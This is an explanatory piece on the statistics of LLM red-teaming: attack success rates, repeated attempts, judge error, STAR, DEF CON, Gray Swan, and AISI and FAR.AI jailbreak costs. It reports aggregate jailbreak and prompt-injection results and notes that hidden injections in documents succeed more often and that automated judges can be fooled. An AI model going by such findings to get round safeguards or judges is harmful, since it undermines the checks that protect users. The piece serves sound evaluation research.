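Chouldechova and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, set out what such an estimate would require. They argue that red-teaming studies often compare rates that estimate different quantities, as if a medical trial compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

To avoid this, researchers need to specify a threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution sets which harmful requests matter and in what proportions. The conditions cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal. Together these define the quantity to be estimated, which the paper calls the attack success probability (α).

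For the pharmacy, the success criteria might be met when the system makes a definite promise of a refund that the policy excludes. The goal distribution might be the refund requests customers sent last month, and the conditions might be that customers use the public website and know nothing about the system prompt. The definition would be complete with a rule that only the first reply to each request counts.

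The paper then gives two conditions that are jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

- Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim someone wants to make.
- Measurement validity means that the observed rates are good estimates of those estimands.

A definition of failure can be precise without being useful. A team could define a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

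Comparisons between types of risk are often incoherent. If a model complies with a larger share of requests about adult content than about crime, it may be more vulnerable on adult content, or the researchers may have written easier requests for that topic. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use of the model, because the two rates would then show how often it complies with each kind in practice.

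### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Suppose each try of an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With a 1 percent chance per try, the results are as follows.

| Tries at the same goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
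| 392 | 98% |

The system is equally safe in every row, so a tester who counts a goal as achieved after a single success can get almost any rate by trying for long enough.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack method on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and 31 percent for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rival had been given only one response per request. For their own method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and had another model pick the most promising one for the judge. The 31 percent was therefore an estimate of how often a single response succeeds, while the 89 percent was roughly an estimate of how often at least one of 392 does.

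Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses to each request at each setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for single responses stayed around 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

This can happen because the same average can hide very different patterns. If two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, the average success rate for single responses is 20 percent, and after 49 tries at each request, still only two of the ten will have succeeded. If each of the ten instead succeeds one time in five, the average is also 20 percent, but after 49 tries at each, all ten will almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Raising the temperature had a milder version of this effect. Many requests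 became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

The paper also questions whether elaborate attack methods outperform simple repetition. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best method had an 88 percent success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat when allowed about fifty tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without any attack, took fifty responses to each at a high temperature, and got 83 percent. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60 percent. The models are from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but repeated tries raise the chance of at least one failure in any model that sometimes fails.

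The number of attempts also affects the results of unscripted sessions, where nobody fixes it. If a new release answers twice as fast, a tester may try forty times to reach a goal instead of twenty in the same period. With a 1 percent chance per try, the probability of at least one success rises from 18 to 33 percent, and the new release looks less safe because it is faster. Anyone with a log of every attempt could detect this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't explain how they calculated their rates, and that others can rarely correct the figures without very detailed records.

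### What the judge does to the rate

The requests can make a rate misleading before anyone judges the responses. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one only asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as writing campaign materials for particular groups, without asking it to do so.

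When the requests are sound, the judge's mistakes can still distort the comparison. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly labels as failures. If α is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. The table shows the results for 100 responses from each system.

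| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures the judge labels as failures | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Acceptable responses the judge labels as failures | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

System B appears 14 points worse although the two systems are equally safe. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so reporting that it is 80 percent accurate on both would not reveal the problem.

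If the judge had the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on both systems, the measured difference in failure rates would be the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 12, but the safer system would still have the lower expected measured rate. A standardised test therefore allows a fair comparison between systems only if the judge's error rates are also similar on each.

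The measured success rate of an attack can depend on which judge scores the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a failure, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same work, an attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 percent when scored by a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the ranking of the two models. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) likewise found that commonly used open-source scanners can report significantly different rates for the same attacks and responses when the evaluator changes.

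*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. The judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and on average it was only slightly better than chance. That average probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that one automated judge had already called harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges find easy. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful responses that first judge missed. The variation between models matters more here than the average, because it makes measured rates of harmful responses hard to compare.

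The researchers also found that some attacks that generate many responses owe much of their apparent success to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a system never fails, but the judge wrongly labels 1 percent of its responses as failures, independently each time. By the formula for repeated attempts, there is a 98 percent chance that the judge will report at least one successful attack in 392 tries at a goal. A person should therefore check any success reported after hundreds of automated attempts.

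Statisticians have a correction for judge error. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges that monitor AI agents, adopts the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and argues that researchers who know a judge's error rate should use it to correct the results they report. Rearranging the formula above gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. But the correction requires separate estimates of the judge's error rates for each system, so people have to label a sample of each system's responses, including ones the judge marked acceptable. If TPR and FPR are close together, the denominator is small, and a small error in either estimate produces a large error in the result.

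### The reply: people compare anyway

Buyers, regulators and developers have to choose between systems or releases, and they will use red-team results to do so even if statisticians advise against it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories already compare their results with those of earlier versions, and regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as the main evidence for oversight. Even red teams that publish no rates make comparisons. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and repair that continue until a system withstands a wide range of attacks, and whoever decides when to stop must judge whether the system is doing better than before.

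In a 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues said that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. In a later position paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, they set out conditions for sound comparison. They ask researchers to define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities being estimated are comparable, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's performance for each system and attack. They exempt from these conditions red teaming that is meant as an existence proof, which can turn up problems nobody had thought of and was never intended to produce a rate.

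Kaur goes further and argues that sceptics underrate clean results. On a benchmark of 520 independent requests, a system with a harm rate of 1 percent has about a 0.5 percent chance of a clean run, while a system with a rate of 0.5 percent has a 7.4 percent chance. A clean run therefore favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the chances are 59 and 77 percent, so a clean run barely helps to distinguish them. Benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

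Kaur adds that at the 1 percent rate, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate in this case, because a harm rate of 1 percent would produce about five failures in 520 requests.

Marta's session shows how little a short run without failures establishes. The agent refused all six of her requests for a refund on medicine alone. Even if those requests were a random sample of the ones customers make, six refusals would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1 percent or more at the same confidence level, she would have needed 299 attempts without a failure.

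However, skilled testers may need far fewer attempts than a benchmark. Kaur extends the calculation to any procedure, including one that adapts as it goes. Suppose a testing campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. A failure to break a system then favours the safe hypothesis by 9 to 1, because it happens with 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. A campaign that breaks 90 percent of both kinds provides no evidence about whether a system is safe. The calculation is correct, but the numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most human testers. To estimate them, an organiser would have to run the same kind of tester on many systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

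Some school and professional exams choose each question according to how the candidate answered the last one and still give comparable scores, so adapting to earlier answers does not rule out measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, proposes a similar approach to red teaming. The exams work because the examiners have estimated the difficulty of every question in advance, from the answers of many earlier candidates. Marta made up her questions during the session, so nobody knew how hard they were. Her results are difficult to compare more because her questions were new than because she chose them in response to the agent's answers.

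### Which conditions a session can meet

A session could satisfy much of what Chouldechova and colleagues ask for.

| What a comparison needs | What a session can do | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|
| The same success criteria | Use a written rule and apply any change to both sets of results | Testers meet cases the rule doesn't cover and decide as they go |
| The same conditions | Fix and record the access, tools and time allowed | Different testers take part, or the same ones have learned from earlier sessions |
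| A known distribution of goals | List the goals in advance and fix how many attempts to spend on each | Testers think of new goals and pursue the promising ones |
| The same way of counting attempts | Log every attempt and compare equal numbers | Testers stop after a success or keep going when they sense one |
| A judge with known errors on each system | Have specialists label a sample of responses from each | One session produces too few responses to estimate the error rates |

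Most of these problems are matters of preparation and record-keeping. The exception is the distribution of goals, because the tester loses much of the freedom to explore if the organiser chooses the goals and the number of attempts at each.

The pharmacy could avoid this problem by separating the search for faults from the measurement of how often they occur. After Marta finds the mixed-order fault, Owen could take a random sample of 300 mixed-order requests from the company's records, send each one once to the old release and once to the new, and have a specialist check the replies. The difference between the two failure rates would be a sound comparison of the releases for first replies to mixed-order requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly suggest using red-team findings to develop new benchmarks. The test would not detect any fault that Marta and her colleagues had not thought of.

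Owen could instead estimate how likely a tester from a defined group is to find a serious failure in ninety minutes. The tester's freedom to choose goals would then be part of the attack being measured, and each session would count as one observation. He would need many testers for this. Suppose ten test the old release and ten others test the new one, and six find a serious failure in the old release but only three in the new. If the releases were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

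## The case that shared charters and rules make sessions comparable

Owen's plan to have ten people test each release would fail if one group had ninety minutes and the other had two hours, or if only one group could read the system prompt. People who favour shared rules think organisers can remove most such differences. They would give every tester an identically worded charter (Feffer and colleagues have studied the effect of wording). They would also fix the time and access, draw all the testers from one pool, and have the same judges apply one written rule. Testers would still decide what to say and how to follow up each answer. Any difference between the two groups' results would then have to come from the releases or from chance.

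This works even when testers differ. If Owen assigns them to releases at random, a skilled tester is as likely to get one release as the other, and he can calculate how much the groups' averages might differ by chance. Suppose testers find four failures each on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of three. With *n* testers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 3 × √(2/*n*), which is 1.34 failures with ten testers per group and 0.42 with a hundred.

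A gap of two failures between the releases would therefore be unconvincing with ten testers per group. If a shared charter halved the standard deviation between testers, the standard error would fall to 0.67, and the same gap would be three standard errors. Without the charter, it would take four times as many testers to reduce the standard error that much.

### How STAR standardises the instructions

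In *STAR*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a method of this kind, which they tried on a single proprietary model. For each conversation, software fills in a template using up to five parameters:

- the rule that the tester should get the model to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the use the tester should pretend to be making of the model, such as looking something up
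- the topic, which the tester chooses before starting
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

A charter for the pharmacy's agent might read: "Get it to promise a refund that the policy excludes. Push moderately hard. Pretend you are returning a gift. Choose the product yourself." This charter is at about the middle of the five levels of exploration.

The software picks the values at random, so testers don't all choose the same easy targets. Random assignment also makes patterns in the model's failures easier to detect afterwards than if testers had chosen which groups to target. In the trial, the combination of race and gender predicted the model's failures better than race and gender separately (*p* = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). An exploratory analysis suggested that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women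 of colour than about white men.

In January 2024, 225 testers living in the United States held 8,360 conversations with the model. The researchers paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. The testing took 1,614 hours, or just under twelve minutes per conversation. The researchers suggested 10 to 15 turns but let testers decide when to stop, and the number of turns varied widely around an average of 16. Anyone using the method to compare two models would also need to keep the number of turns the same, because a model whose conversations ran longer would have more chances to fail.

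Detailed comparisons also need a lot of testing. Suppose the pharmacy wants a separate failure rate for each of the 60 combinations of four kinds of refund, three levels of pressure and five kinds of customer. Even ten twelve-minute conversations per combination would take 120 hours, or eighty 90-minute sessions.

### Matching and arbitration

Two people rate each conversation on a four-step scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain why. Medical professionals rate answers about medicine, fact-checkers rate those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group rate hate speech and stereotypes. If the two ratings are at least two steps apart, a third person with the same kind of background reads the conversation and both explanations, then adds a rating. The researchers call this arbitration and keep all three ratings.

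Arbitration misses one kind of disagreement that affects success rates. If one rater chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other chooses "probably didn't", their ratings are only one step apart, so the conversation doesn't go to an arbitrator, even though only one of them has recorded a failure. An organiser who wants a single success rate needs another rule for counting these cases.

The raters did not agree very closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.50 on the four-step scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. By a common rule of thumb, values below about 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions, though the researchers consider theirs reasonable and in line with earlier red-teaming work. Some raters had read the instructions differently. For instance, they disagreed about whether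 a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule, and about whether to blame the model when a tester had pushed it into a bad answer. A more precise rule could settle such cases.

The choice of raters also affected the results. To test the effect of matching raters to the targeted group, the researchers had people outside the group rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes as well. Members of the group found a broken rule in 45 percent of cases and outsiders in 39 percent, according to one of the paper's tables (the main text gives 30 percent for outsiders). The difference was statistically significant for hate speech, at 50 against 41 percent, but not for stereotypes. A company that changed its raters between releases could therefore see its failure rate move by several points without any change in the model's behaviour. Matching the testers to the targeted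 group, by contrast, made no significant difference to how often their attacks succeeded.

### Did STAR cover more ground?

*STAR* also claims improved coverage in its abstract, but the evidence is weak. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: their own trial, an Anthropic red-teaming dataset released in 2022, a 2023 contest at the DEF CON hacker convention, and a collection that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behaviour. Software placed similar conversations close together on a map and divided the map into twenty clusters, and the researchers then judged the spread by eye. In the main text they describe their own conversations as less clustered than the others, but in the map's caption they say that coverage was similar.

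The paper's counts, however, suggest that STAR's conversations were the most concentrated, at least by the crude measure of how many fell into the three largest clusters. The share was 56 percent for STAR, 52 percent for Anthropic and 43 percent for DEF CON. This is unsurprising, because STAR's instructions concentrated on a few rules. The counts do support a more modest claim in the paper, that STAR's testers covered the topics they were instructed to test. Conversations about bias against women, racism and medicine filled its three largest clusters, as the researchers had intended.

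The trial covered one model at one point in time, so it did not test whether two such exercises would produce comparable failure rates. The researchers say only that comparisons between exercises become more reliable as their parameters become more similar.

A later exercise in Asia used similar matching. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together specialists in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies from nine countries. According to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the participants worked out how bias appears in each country, then tested models for it in their own languages. This should improve judgements about each country. But if "bias" means something different in Japan and in Indonesia, the two countries' totals don't measure quite the same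 thing.

### Large public exercises

Several public exercises have put hundreds or thousands of testers under one set of rules.

| Exercise | Testers | Time | What they tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 | 50 minutes each | Models from eight developers, on 21 tasks | 2,702 submissions |
| DEF CON 32, 2024 | 495 | Two days | One model with a safety filter | 200 flaw reports; $7,400 in awards |
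| ARIA's open qualifying round, 2024 | 457 enrolled | September to October | Three models in three scenarios | Top scorers eligible for a further exercise |
| Gray Swan agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About a month | 22 models in 44 scenarios | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, 2025 | 217 active | Ten days | 11 challenges | About 98% completed the first challenge and 34% the last |

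In the 2023 DEF CON contest, participants tried to get past the safeguards of eight models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The contest was "jeopardy-style", meaning that contestants pick tasks from a board. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that they had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all.

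ITPro Today reported that 76 percent of submissions involving faulty mathematics succeeded, as did 61 percent of those involving false geography and 45 percent of those involving false legal information. Contestants exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, or about 61 for every submission. They presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, so the percentages show how often the judges agreed with them, not how often the models failed. Even if a model gave only one wrong sum in a thousand, a high percentage of the mathematics submissions against it could succeed.

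The organisers of the following year's exercise asked for more evidence. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (CSET, 2024) explains that the exercise moved from single prompts that worked against several models to the process of reporting flaws in one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and in contradiction with the model's documentation. Software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

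The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one bad answer rather than a systematic flaw. Participants found this frustrating, so on the first day the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants responded with many single prompts that got round the safety filter, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. A count of findings from the first afternoon would therefore reflect different rules from a count made the next morning.

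While processing reports, the panel discovered that the safety filter's settings were more permissive than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal. Comparisons between participants were unaffected because everyone had tested the same system, but anyone comparing the results with a later test of "OLMo with its filter" would have needed to know about these settings.

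*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The programme used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious risks. In one, red teamers tried to make an application reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They could also succeed by making it withhold something harmless, so an application could not do well by refusing everything. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* suggested strategies for each scenario, which probably helped beginners but may have made their attacks more alike.

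The pilot shows how much judgements can vary even when annotators have the same instructions. NIST (2025) reports 964 annotations on the risks in the conversations. Annotators said the application had violated a guardrail in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they couldn't tell in 111. Violations made up 29 percent of the definite answers. In a separate table of calibrated answers, the share is 18 percent (49 of 267). The two tables may cover different mixes of conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

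NIST also gives example red-teaming risk scores for three of the applications, ranging from 2.88 to 3.55 out of 10. The applications were tested and scored using shared methods, but NIST warns readers not to compare the scores because each application was doing a different task.

Humane Intelligence ran an open qualifying round alongside the pilot. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that any adult living in the United States could enrol. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference in October 2024. This was a sensible way to find good testers, but it meant the second exercise drew on a much more skilled group than the first.

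Other contests do not select their testers, but some people who register drop out. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, counted 504 registrations but only 217 active participants for the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest. The contest's challenge completion rates describe the people who took part, who may have been more skilled or determined than those who dropped out.

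### One crowd against 22 models

The best example of what shared rules can do is the agent competition that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants attacked AI agents in the same simulated workplaces, with the same goals and success criteria. The agents were anonymous, so participants couldn't favour a developer. Programs and language models judged the attempts, and participants could appeal, ultimately to human experts.

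These conditions make the results much easier to compare than figures from separate company reports. They also allowed the researchers to test whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked against others. Attacks that had worked against the more robust models tended to work against the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses.

Even so, the headline rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4 percent of individual attempts succeeded. The paper's main figure is 12.7 percent because it divides successes by user sessions, which here means interactions with an agent, not timed blocks of testing. If the measure is whether anyone ever got a model to commit each kind of violation, the rate is 100 percent for every model. All three rates are correct, but only the first two can show differences between the models.

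Another weakness of the ranking is that it can depend on how participants chose to attack each model. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a document, succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 percent. The organisers encouraged participants to try both kinds, but participants decided how to spend their time. Suppose two equally safe models both have exactly these failure rates. If participants use hidden attacks in 20 percent of their sessions with the first model and 50 percent with the second, the overall rates will be 10.0 and 16.4 percent, and the second model will look much worse.

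Organisers can correct for this by calculating a rate for each scenario and type of attack, then weighting these rates the same way for every model. They can't easily correct for participants improving with practice. The researchers warn that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated rate because it was added to the competition late, when participants had presumably had weeks of practice on other models. Randomly assigning participants to models, with every model available from the start, would deal with both problems, but it would take away some of the freedom that attracts volunteers.

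The researchers later built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. Every model faces the same attacks, which removes differences in effort. However, the researchers had chosen at most five successful attacks for each combination of model and goal. A model from the competition therefore faced some attacks chosen because they had already worked on it, which gives newer models an advantage unrelated to their safety.

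### What the official guides standardise

Government guides to red teaming standardise less than these exercises did. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out fifteen steps, from approving a proposal to following up on repairs. It recommends that the team include someone who can plan and carry out attacks and someone who knows the AI system. Before testing, the team gathers details such as the system prompt, the model's settings and the filters on its inputs and outputs.

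Each organisation decides what level of safety to require, and may adapt the procedure. Where necessary, the red team can ask colleagues to switch off monitoring or ignore its alerts during the exercise. This optional step could affect results directly, because testers at a company that takes it may face different defences from testers at a company that leaves its monitoring on.

IMDA also distinguishes targeted red teaming, which starts from a list of risks, from open-ended red teaming, which looks for problems nobody has listed. It recommends specialists in the relevant risks for targeted red teaming and a mix of people for open-ended red teaming. Its suggested measures include the shares of acceptable responses and refusals, and the number of turns before an unsafe response. It prefers simple scoring scales because people apply them more consistently, and encourages human checks on automated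 judges.

But IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, arguing that a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It also lets the organiser decide the number of testers and the length of sessions. Two companies could follow either guide carefully and still produce figures that aren't comparable. The planned ISO/IEC specification could help by supplying common definitions, but comparable rates also require the same tasks and the same way of counting attempts.

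### Prizes and blind spots

Rewards can change what testers look for, even when the charter stays the same. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer at DEF CON 32 who started with single prompts, kept going because of the $50 awards, and eventually produced systematic evidence. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. A policy researcher instead showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, which led the panel to change the model's documentation. Most participants concentrated on getting past the safety filter, as one might expect at a hacker convention, so the number of reports on each topic is a poor guide to where the model was weakest.

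The agent competition offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. Some participants found ways to satisfy the automated judges without causing the intended failure. In a scenario where the agent was not supposed to speak French, one participant got credit for having it repeat a single French word that looks like an English one. Paying testers for their time, as the STAR researchers did, avoids the incentive to do this but also gives them less reason to persist with a difficult attack.

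A more basic objection is that people working from the same charter are likely to miss the same things. The STAR researchers' map provides some evidence. Two of its clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and image analysis, contained 44 percent of the conversations that ordinary users had flagged. They contained only 1.3 percent of the STAR conversations, and less than 1 percent of those from Anthropic and from DEF CON.

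Part of this gap may come from differences in writing style or in what people could do with the models. STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, for example. Users may also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, which a red team might reasonably ignore. Still, STAR's conversations were spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups its designers had chosen, and this did not reveal the areas they had left out.

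Owen could deal with some of this by splitting each session. A tester might spend the first hour on a shared charter and the last thirty minutes on anything that seemed promising. Owen would compare releases using only the first hour, and treat failures from the last thirty minutes as problems to fix and ideas for the next charter. He should make any change to the shared charter for both releases at once, or the comparison would be unfair.

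He would also need to decide in advance how to treat failures that turn up during the first hour but fall outside the charter. NIST asked its red teamers to report harmful results outside the assigned scenario, and STAR's testers noted whether the model had broken any other rule. In STAR's attacks aimed at particular demographic groups, testers who belonged to the group got the model to break some rule in 41 percent of conversations, against 35 percent for outsiders. When only the assigned rule is counted, the order reverses, with 26 percent for members and 29 percent for outsiders. Neither difference is statistically significant, but excluding off-charter failures lowers the members' rate by 15 points and the outsiders' by 6.

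## The case for measuring the effort needed to break a system

Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke all 22 models, so recording only whether a model could fail would not have distinguished between them. The models differed in how much work it took to break them, and some researchers think testers should compare that work, measured in expert hours or money.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI writes in its announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "every frontier AI model has a price to break". OpenAI similarly accepts, in its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, that any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable attacks that get it to answer most forbidden requests in a category. It aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. In the same way, any safe will open for a burglar with enough time and tools,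 so a buyer wants to know how long it will hold.

Measuring effort also avoids the problem that repeated attempts push up a success rate, because the extra attempts count as extra work. The organiser has to define what counts as breaking the system and time the testers, but testers remain free to explore, choosing their own goals and how many attempts to spend on each.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

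The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would work on requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about forty times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

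The expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time somebody else had spent discovering it, while the 7 hours include developing a new attack. This accounts for part of the difference between the two times, but the difference still matters in practice because real attackers can also look up public weaknesses.

The institute gives a single time for each system, without the number of testers or a range. Suppose each time comes from one expert who succeeded once, and that an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search. Search times would then vary so much by chance that the 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio would run from just over 1 to about 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but two searches are too few to show that it was forty times harder.

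The UK government announced the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute didn't name the systems or their developers in its account, so the gap may partly reflect which companies made them. Other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, suggest that the developer matters a lot.

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
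|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request, same model | Other harmful requests: about 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |

The effort needed also depends on the attacker's access to the model. According to the summary of the talk, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Attackers can remove some of an open-weight model's safeguards.

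A claim that a model "takes five hours to break" therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of request and what kind of access were involved. One report could correctly give the model's time as five hours and another could give it as ten minutes. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

### What $58 buys

FAR.AI measured effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

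The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they ran the full set.

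| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Reported cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 is an average, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. This average can't be calculated when no jailbreaks are found, so the $14,200 comes from a different formula. It estimates what an attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak if they ran a cheap check on each attack and paid for a full test only when the attack looked promising. For a model with no jailbreaks, the researchers used the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with finding none.

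This second formula gives a cost of $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini in the four domains where random search found anything. These are the right figures to compare with $14,200, which is still at least 69 times the cost on Grok and 24 times the cost on Gemini, so the main result holds.

Biology is the exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models, and all four are listed at over $14,200. This result doesn't fit the statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

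The judge, a set of three automated checks by a language model, may also partly explain the biology result. When people labelled 600 responses, they found that the judge had missed 33 percent of the successful attacks in biology and 11 percent in cybersecurity. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, an attack that always worked would score only 67 percent, below the bar. The miss rate for strong attacks is probably lower, because the researchers drew most of the sample evenly from responses the judge had accepted as successes and ones it had rejected, and a strong attack produces few rejections. The sample contained no successful attacks on earlier Claude and GPT models, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's miss rate for them.

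The costs also depend on the assumption that the attacker saves money by running a cheap first check. Without that check, the median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied this and several other assumptions, and the order of the models never changed, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

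The researchers' method is closer to a scripted test than to exploration, although they describe it as a "search". They fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance, including the follow-up messages, and changed none of them in response to a model's answers. They left out adaptive methods as too expensive to run on this scale, but acknowledged that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

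Using the same attacks on every model makes the comparison fairer, but the measured effort applies only to this kind of search. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 77 percent were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46 percent for Gemini, compared with 6 and 2 percent of the random attacks. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any model and could not learn from the models' answers. Someone who could do both would presumably do better.

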